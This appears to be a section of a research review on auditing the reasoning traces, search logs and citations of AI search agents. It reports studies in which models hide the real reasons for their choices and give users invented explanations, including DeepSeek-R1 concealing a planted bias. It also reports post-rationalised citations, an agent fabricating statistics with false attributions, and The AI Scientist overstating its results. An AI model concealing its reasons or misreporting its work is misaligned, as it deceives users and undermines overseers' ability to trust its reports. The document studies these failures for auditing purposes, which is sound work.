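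Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, avoided the uncertainty about what a model had used by planting a reason in its reasoning trace, a method they call Thought Injection. They asked three open-weight models for lists that nearly always included one particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a thought telling the model to leave that item out, for either a plausible or an extreme reason. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and the extreme reason was that the model hated humans. Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein wasn't on the list.

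| | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Qwen3-235B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, no inserted thought | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Included the item, plausible reason | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Included the item, extreme reason | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |
| Disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |

The inserted thoughts clearly changed the lists, as in the earlier experiments on injected reasoning. But when asked why, the models rarely gave the inserted reasons, especially the extreme one. They gave other reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

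The disclosure rates may be too low for two reasons. First, Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it in all 30,000 runs with an inserted thought. If they asked it every time, the rates include runs in which the model had listed the item and had no omission to explain. Second, the model may not have been able to read its earlier thoughts. Qwen3-8B drops them by default, and if Hao and colleagues kept that setting, the model could only guess at why it had left the item out.

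DeepSeek-R1 could read them in at least one run, where it recalled the hatred of humans in its new reasoning and wrote, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." It then gave the user an academic explanation based on when Einstein did his main work. The system prompt in this run stated that the model's thinking was private, which may have encouraged the concealment. In another run, the model described the omission in its new reasoning as a deliberate provocation, so someone reading only that passage would not have found the inserted reason.

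The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on an agent's later explanations than against relying on its trace. The inserted reason was in the original trace, where anyone with the full log could have found it. To learn why a search agent chose a page, the thought it wrote at the time is the best place to start, and an explanation it produces later deserves little weight.

### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

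Planted hints are artificial, so models might be more faithful on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Exactly one question in each pair should get a yes.

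In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. For the first question, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. For the second, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and also answered no. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but the model didn't apply the hemisphere comparison to the second question, where it would have led to a yes.

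To avoid counting random errors, Arcuschin and colleagues classed a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one than the other. The model also had to lean toward yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and the less accurate answers had to go in that direction. By these criteria, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

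Claude's 0.04% is compatible with its 25% acknowledgement rate in the hint test. The 25% is calculated only from runs in which a known influence changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, most of which probably involved no strong bias, and their method detects only one form of unfaithfulness. Still, the low rates for reasoning models suggest that this form was already rare in the better models of 2025.

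Another, more innocent explanation is that the model may recall different facts when a question is reversed, and reason honestly from them to a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain everything, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside a model before it began reasoning. They call this evidence preliminary and don't claim to have established the cause.

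In many of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed a fact, for example by giving the same film different release dates. A search agent's log would make this easier to catch, because the retrieved page contains the date. A log helps less when the model changes its standard of comparison, as Gemini did. Both of its arguments would fit the same pages about the river and the salt flat, so an auditor would have to ask the reversed question to notice.

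## Which parts of a trace can be audited

An auditor can use a search agent's log to confirm which queries the program sent, which results came back and which pages it opened. For the model's thoughts, the log shows only that the model wrote the text. The auditor should therefore first identify what produced each part of the trace.

| Part | Who produces it | What it can prove | How to check it | What it cannot prove |
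|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | The model | The model wrote this text at this point | Look up its factual claims in a source | The claims are true, or the thought led to the next step |
| Query | The model writes it and the program sends it | What the agent searched for | Compare it with the question and with names the agent had already retrieved | Why the model chose it |
| Action | The model requests it and the program carries it out | A search ran or a page opened | Match the request to the program's record | The model used the result |
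| Observation | The search tool or website | What text the program gave the model | Compare the saved text with the source | The text is true, or the model relied on it |
| Passage span | The author of the source | The source contains these words | Find the exact words and read around them | The source is right, or the answer came from it |
| Citation | Usually the model | Which source the answer points to | Open the source and look for the claim | The model used that source |
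| Answer | The model | What the agent told the user | Compare it with sources | The agent reached it by the steps in the trace |

Even a faithful thought is no evidence that its claims are true, so the thought is the weakest item here for anyone checking facts.

A single log entry sometimes mixes what the program recorded with what the model wrote. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) describes a log format that stores the identifier of each page the agent opened and a reason for opening it. The program can confirm the identifier, but the reason is presumably the model's own text, and logging it doesn't make it more reliable. The format also stores the search service's raw response separately from the version the model saw. The two can differ because a program may shorten results before passing them on. In one logged run, the agent searched once, opened no pages and answered from the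 list of results.

A search the model requests may also never happen. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that 11.3% of the search calls from one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, were malformed, mostly because the agent wrote its queries in a format the program didn't accept. These calls never reached the search tool, but someone who read only the model's text would have counted them as searches.

An observation can be in the log without affecting what comes next. In an example from *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a faulty calculator returns 29 when the correct value is 30. The model correctly continues with 30, without using the calculator again or mentioning the error. Anyone who assumed that the model had used the calculator's result would be wrong.

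### A worked audit

The run below is invented as an illustration, but the family relationships are real. The question is "Who is the father-in-law of Queen Hyojeong?", which GPT-3 got wrong from memory after naming the wrong husband. Suppose a search agent does the following:

1. It searches for "Queen Hyojeong" and opens her page, which names her husband as King Heonjong.
2. It searches for "King Heonjong father" and opens the king's page, which names his father as Crown Prince Hyomyeong.
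3. It answers in three sentences: Queen Hyojeong's husband was King Heonjong; Heonjong's father was Crown Prince Hyomyeong; her father-in-law was therefore Crown Prince Hyomyeong. The first two sentences both cite the queen's page, and the third has no citation.

The auditor begins with the queries. The first uses a name from the question. The second contains "Heonjong", which isn't in the question, so the auditor looks for where the name first appears in the log. In this run, it first appears on the queen's page, which the model opened before writing the query. If the query had come first, the name would have had to come from memory or a guess. Memory is still possible here, because the model may have been able to produce the name before it opened the page.

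A well-formed query can also contain the wrong name. A search for "King Gojong father" would run normally and return a real page about the wrong king. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that when a valid command with a wrong value went through, agents failed two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, and that they rarely repeated the command with the right value.

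Next, the auditor finds a passage span for each link. One span must identify Heonjong as the queen's husband, and another must identify Hyomyeong as Heonjong's father. Searching for the exact name can miss a supporting page, because Hyomyeong also has a posthumous title, King Munjo, and the page might use only that title.

The auditor can now calculate citation recall:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources support ÷ claims that need a source

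The queen's page supports the first sentence. In this example it doesn't name Heonjong's father, so it doesn't support the second. The third sentence only draws a conclusion from the other two. The scoring prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) doesn't require a citation for a summary of claims that already have citations, and it gives zero to a factual claim that needs a citation and has none. Citation recall is therefore 1/2. A stricter scorer who required a citation for the third sentence would calculate 1/3.

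The answer is correct under either rule, and changing one citation to the king's page would raise the first score to 1. Citation recall measures how much of the answer a reader can verify from its citations. The scorer also has to check individual claims. *ProvenAI* (2026) compares the titles of the cited documents with those of the needed documents, so an answer that cited both pages but attached each to the wrong sentence would receive a full score.

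An auditor can test whether the answer depended on the king's page by deleting the passage that names his father and rerunning the agent from that point. *Bridge Evidence* does this with whole documents, removing one of the ten results at a chosen search step and keeping everything before that step identical. Models often give different answers across runs, so the auditor should run both the original and the edited version several times.

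| What the agent does after the deletion | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Reports that it can't establish who the father was | The original answer probably depended on the passage |
| Finds his name on another page | The agent could replace the passage |
| Gives the same answer although no page names him | The model could answer from memory |

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) includes an example of the first outcome. An agent had to name the city where a museum's founder was born. After the passage about her birthplace was removed, the agent replied that the evidence identified the founder but not where she was born.

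The third outcome shows that the model could have used its memory in the original run, but not that it did. Deleting text can also disrupt a run for reasons unrelated to what the text says. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) controls for this by comparing the effect of removing cited evidence with the effect of removing an equal amount of uncited evidence. For the king's page, the auditor could delete a sentence of similar length about something else.

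Replacing the father's name with an invented one would give a clearer result than deleting it. If the agent then gives the invented name, the answer came from the page, because the model can't have memorized that name.

### What search logs reveal

Reruns require access to the agent, but an auditor can learn a lot from an existing log if someone has labelled the documents that contain the answer. BrowseComp-Plus has such labels, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues used them to compare agents on the same questions. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved at least one of these documents and others retrieved none. The first group answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the second 2.2%.

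Because the comparison is within each question, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. The 2.2% suggests that these agents could rarely answer from memory. However, an agent that half knew the answer might have written a better query, so the documents may not account for the whole gap. BrowseComp-Plus questions are also unusually hard, and a missing page would be a weaker sign of a wrong answer on an easier question, like the one about Lost Gravity.

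Liu, Zhu and colleagues divided the wrong answers into *retrieval gaps*, where the agent never found a document with the answer, and *utilisation gaps*, where it found one but still answered wrongly. Retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of the errors for five of the six agents, and utilisation gaps made up 52% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. Better queries would help with retrieval gaps, and better reading and checking would help with utilisation gaps. Some utilisation gaps are partial retrieval failures, because the agent had found only some of the labelled documents.

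"Found" here means only that a document appeared in the search results. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied what happened next. They gave two agents 100 questions each and, with each question, a wrong answer presented as a tentative guess, usually one the same model had given without searching.

| Runs with the wrong guess | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
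|---|---|---|
| Final answer repeated the guess | 10 | 21 |
| Of these, the right page was in the search results | 8 | 0 |
| Of these, the agent opened the right page | 3 | 0 |

Both agents repeated wrong guesses, but judging by their logs, they had different problems. Nemotron never found the right page in these runs, while Qwen3.5 usually found it but didn't open it. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The agents saw a 500-character preview of each page, so they may have learned something from pages they never opened.

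Pagadala and colleagues tested these explanations on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. When they put the right page at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36–46% of runs. When they put the decisive passage directly into the context, accuracy rose over ordinary search by 57 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. Even then, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and returned no answer.

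These results are a good reason not to assume that a retrieved page was read. Pagadala and colleagues recommend that a trace record the queries, the ranked results, the versions of the pages opened, the exact passages added to the context, the reason the run stopped and the final answer. They warn that these records can't establish which evidence the model relied on.

### Tracing a citation error to one agent

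The Hyojeong run involved one model and two pages, but deep research systems, which write long reports with citations, often divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. A fact or its citation can be lost each time one agent passes text to another.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find where this happens. They test each agent only against the text it received, as if that text were correct. For each sentence an agent writes, a language model goes through these checks:

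1. It finds all the passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside any of these passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations also appear on the sentence. If these aren't enough to support it, the error is *insufficient citations*.

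Suppose the orchestrator writes that Heonjong's father was Crown Prince Hyomyeong. It could make any of the four errors with the same true sentence.

| Error | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Nothing the orchestrator received names the father |
| Uncited input reliance | A researcher's note names him but gives no source |
| Uncited output | The note cites the king's page, but the orchestrator leaves out the citation |
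| Insufficient citations | The orchestrator cites the queen's page but leaves out the king's page |

Hirsch and colleagues trace an error in the final report by testing the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator made a mistake, they attribute the error to it and stop. Otherwise, they follow the supporting passage back to the agent that wrote it and test that agent. They applied the method to three open-source systems, using 20 research tasks.

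| System | Citation recall of reports (%) | Orchestrator's sampled sentences with errors (%) | Errors in reports traced to orchestrator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7 | 30.9 | 84.7 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 16.8 | 52.6 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 92.5 | 100.0 |

For AI-Q, 84.7% corresponds to 200 of 236 errors. About 31% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations, and the rest involved citations.

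AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, more than twice the orchestrator's rate, but the method traced only 14.8% of the errors in the reports to it. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and partly because the method tests the orchestrator first. If both agents made an error affecting the same sentence, the search stops at the orchestrator. The 84.7% of errors traced to the orchestrator is therefore not an estimate of how many would disappear if the orchestrator were perfect.

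Hirsch and colleagues checked the method against human labels for 50 AI-Q sentences. It gave exactly the same label for 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. This is good enough to find a weak component in a system, but an auditor shouldn't rely on a single verdict without reading the text. The researchers didn't check the labels for the other two systems this way.

Two simple fixes were tested on 50 tasks. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the researcher's notes with excerpts from the original pages raised it to 69.7%. The standard error of each average was between 3 and 4 points, so the gains are plausible but uncertain.

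Hirsch and colleagues used the log in the audit to discard any cited web address that the system had never retrieved. They checked claims against the saved text of each page because a live page may change or disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for these systems don't check whether cited addresses exist. It quotes citation accuracy figures from a 2025 benchmark, ranging from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Those figures measure whether cited pages support the claims they are cited for, so a report could score well while leaving many claims uncited.

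A report can also look good with very poor citations. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that didn't contain them, but its reports scored about as well for overall quality as MS-Agent's.

### Citations added after the answer

A citation can pass all of these checks and still name a source the model didn't use. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the source was in the model's context, supports the statement and helped cause it. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says it is Berlin. The model may have read the answer there, or it may have answered from memory and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call *post-rationalisation*.

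The output is the same either way, so *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers have to study the model's internal activity to tell the two apart. Researchers without that access can edit the documents and check whether the citations change.

Wallat and colleagues tested citations by Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to write answers with citations. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited one document, added the phrase to the end of another document and asked the question again. The model cited the second document for the phrase 57% of the time when that document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was a random document.

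Wallat and colleagues' experiment measures how often a planted phrase leads to a citation, only among answers that repeated the phrase. It doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised, so it doesn't support their conclusion that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a missing control. They asked how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words:

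effect of planting = P(cite | words planted) − P(cite | words not planted)

In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

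The study compared the Qwen model with three search agents trained from it. Each figure is the percentage of claims for which the model switched its citation to a passage that contained planted words and that it had not cited for that claim before.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
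| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the original model's result as roughly one citation in seven on the three datasets based on Wikipedia. The combined count for those datasets is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. Training on correct answers did not detectably improve the result, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. The study could probably have detected a change of about seven points, so smaller improvements remain possible.

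Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but it kept the agents from searching as they had been trained to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions and 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

The meaning of a moved citation is also debatable. The instructions were to answer only from the passages, and the planted passage now contained some of the answer's words, so citing it could count as following instructions, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. The test can expose fragile citations, but it can't show that citations that stay put are faithful, because a model answering from memory might still choose the article about Ledger as the best match.

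Some systems repair citations after writing a draft. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tried several repairs with a small model on a laptop, including removing unsupported claims, rewriting them and reattaching their citations. The repairs raised the share of citations that supported their claims but didn't improve a combined score that also counted how many of the right sources the model cited.

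Giving the model more source text before it wrote was more useful than repairing its citations afterwards. When Chaganti increased the text shown from each retrieved source from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims with support rose from 0.45 to 0.58, and the combined score rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.22. A repaired citation can still help a reader verify a claim, but it records where the system found support after writing the claim.

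### Unsupported claims that later steps reuse

An agent can make an early error and cite every later step correctly. Suppose it wrongly assumes that Queen Hyojeong's husband was King Gojong, searches for Gojong's father and finds a reliable page naming Heungseon Daewongun. The page supports what the agent writes about Gojong, but every later step depends on the first assumption, which no page supports.

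In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied errors in 2,790 runs by three models in two agent programs. They divided each run into segments with a single local goal, such as finding a page or comparing candidates. Language models proposed errors, and human experts reviewed them and added others. A segment counted as an error if it introduced, relied on or repeated a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses didn't count.

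An error appeared in at least one segment in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the runs that ended successfully, so checking only the final answers would have missed many errors. Wang and colleagues built a test called TELBench from 1,000 of the runs with errors, in which an auditing system has to find the faulty segments.

They also built such a system, DRIFT, which follows claims through the run:

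1. It lists the claims that matter to the answer and notes where each one first appears, where it first affects the search or answer, and which later segments reuse it.
2. It looks for evidence in the run and labels the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. It marks the segments that commit to an unsupported or contradicted claim, reuse it or put it in the answer.

For the mistaken Hyojeong run, the list could include an entry like this:

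| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Queen Hyojeong's husband was King Gojong |
| First appears | First thought |
| First affects the run | Query about Gojong's father |
| Reused in | Final answer |
| Support | Missing |

If the agent later opened the queen's page and read about Heonjong, the claim's support would change to "conflicting". A query that only tested Gojong as one possibility would not be an error, because the agent wouldn't yet have accepted the claim.

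DRIFT did much better than asking a language model to read the whole run and list the errors. With four different models, the F1 score for finding faulty segments rose from 22–34 to 48–55. But DRIFT correctly identified the first error in only 20–24% of runs. An auditor could use it to decide which parts of a long trace to read, but would still have to work out where the problem began. The labels may also favour errors that language models notice easily, since models made the initial proposals.

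### Claim-level links

DRIFT has to reconstruct the links between claims and evidence after the run. In *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues propose that agents store these links as they work. W3C PROV, an existing World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes how something was produced in terms of entities, activities and agents. It can record that a program opened two pages and produced a report, but Rasheed and colleagues argue that an auditor also needs to know which passage supports each claim and which passages contradict it.

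The AI Scientist, an automated research system, reported that it had made training a neural network more efficient, but its results showed 23% more computation and 18% more running time. The logs contained the code and the results, but evaluators needed hours to work out how the system had arrived at its claim.

In the proposed graph, sources lead to reasoning steps and reasoning steps lead to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts". Rasheed and colleagues define four measures:

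- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that an auditor can trace all the way back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source actually supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

In the worked audit, provenance soundness is only 1/2 because the queen's page doesn't name Heonjong's father. Counting links would give full coverage, since both factual claims have a citation.

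The reasoning steps are the weak part of the proposal. If the model writes them, they are just thoughts in a more structured format, and an auditor has no more reason than before to believe that they describe how the model reached the claim. The links from claims to passages don't have this problem, since a reader can open the passage and check. Scoring the links automatically would bring back the disagreements between scorers that affected the link-by-link tests. Rasheed and colleagues offer a position paper with a constructed example, so they haven't yet shown that their graph makes real audits faster.

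*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests testing any such system by checking whether a program can list every unsupported claim in a report, trace a number back to its source and find what caused a change of plan. A log of every prompt and tool call would fail this test if nobody could use it to answer these questions. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) separates whether the record is structurally intact from whether the evidence supports the claim, since an intact record can still contain an irrelevant page.

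Links between claims and passages also can't reveal evidence the agent never read. A report on a medical treatment could cite five favourable trials accurately and miss ten unfavourable ones. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) tries to correct for this by estimating which way each available document points and how likely the agent was to read it. On questions from medical reviews, the corrected estimate of the evidence's direction was 39.4% less sensitive to the order of the search results than a simple average over the documents read. The method needs a record of the documents the agent could have chosen and the probability of choosing each one, which an ordinary list of citations doesn't provide.

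### What products show their users

An outside auditor can check only what the developer makes available. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Tongyi DeepResearch provides its queries, retrieved pages, intermediate summaries and reasoning, while Google's Gemini Deep Research provides only the addresses of the pages it visited and summaries of what it retrieved.

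A summary of the reasoning is a middle option. Rasheed and colleagues describe OpenAI as using a second model, such as o3-mini, to summarise reasoning traces. Users who see only the summary have to trust both that the original reasoning was faithful and that the second model kept the important parts. Young found that words related to a hint appeared far more often in the reasoning than in the answer, which suggests that a summary could leave out references to the hint.

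Hiding the evidence makes it harder to check whether an answer is true than hiding the reasoning does. A user who has the queries, the saved pages and the citations can do most of the Hyojeong audit without reading any of the reasoning. A user who has only the page addresses can check what a page contains today but not what the agent received. A summary of the retrieved text can't replace the original passage either, because the system wrote the summary.

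Developers have reasons to limit what they release. *Actions with Receipts* notes that detailed logs can contain sensitive source text or information that identifies people, and recommends controls on who can read the logs and how long they are kept.

Limited access to traces also affects what researchers can learn. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* ran its main experiments on Tongyi DeepResearch partly because its full traces were available. Hirsch and colleagues studied open-source systems. Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied models with open weights, as did Pagadala and colleagues. The error rates in these studies may not apply to closed commercial products, whose traces outsiders often can't examine in the same detail.
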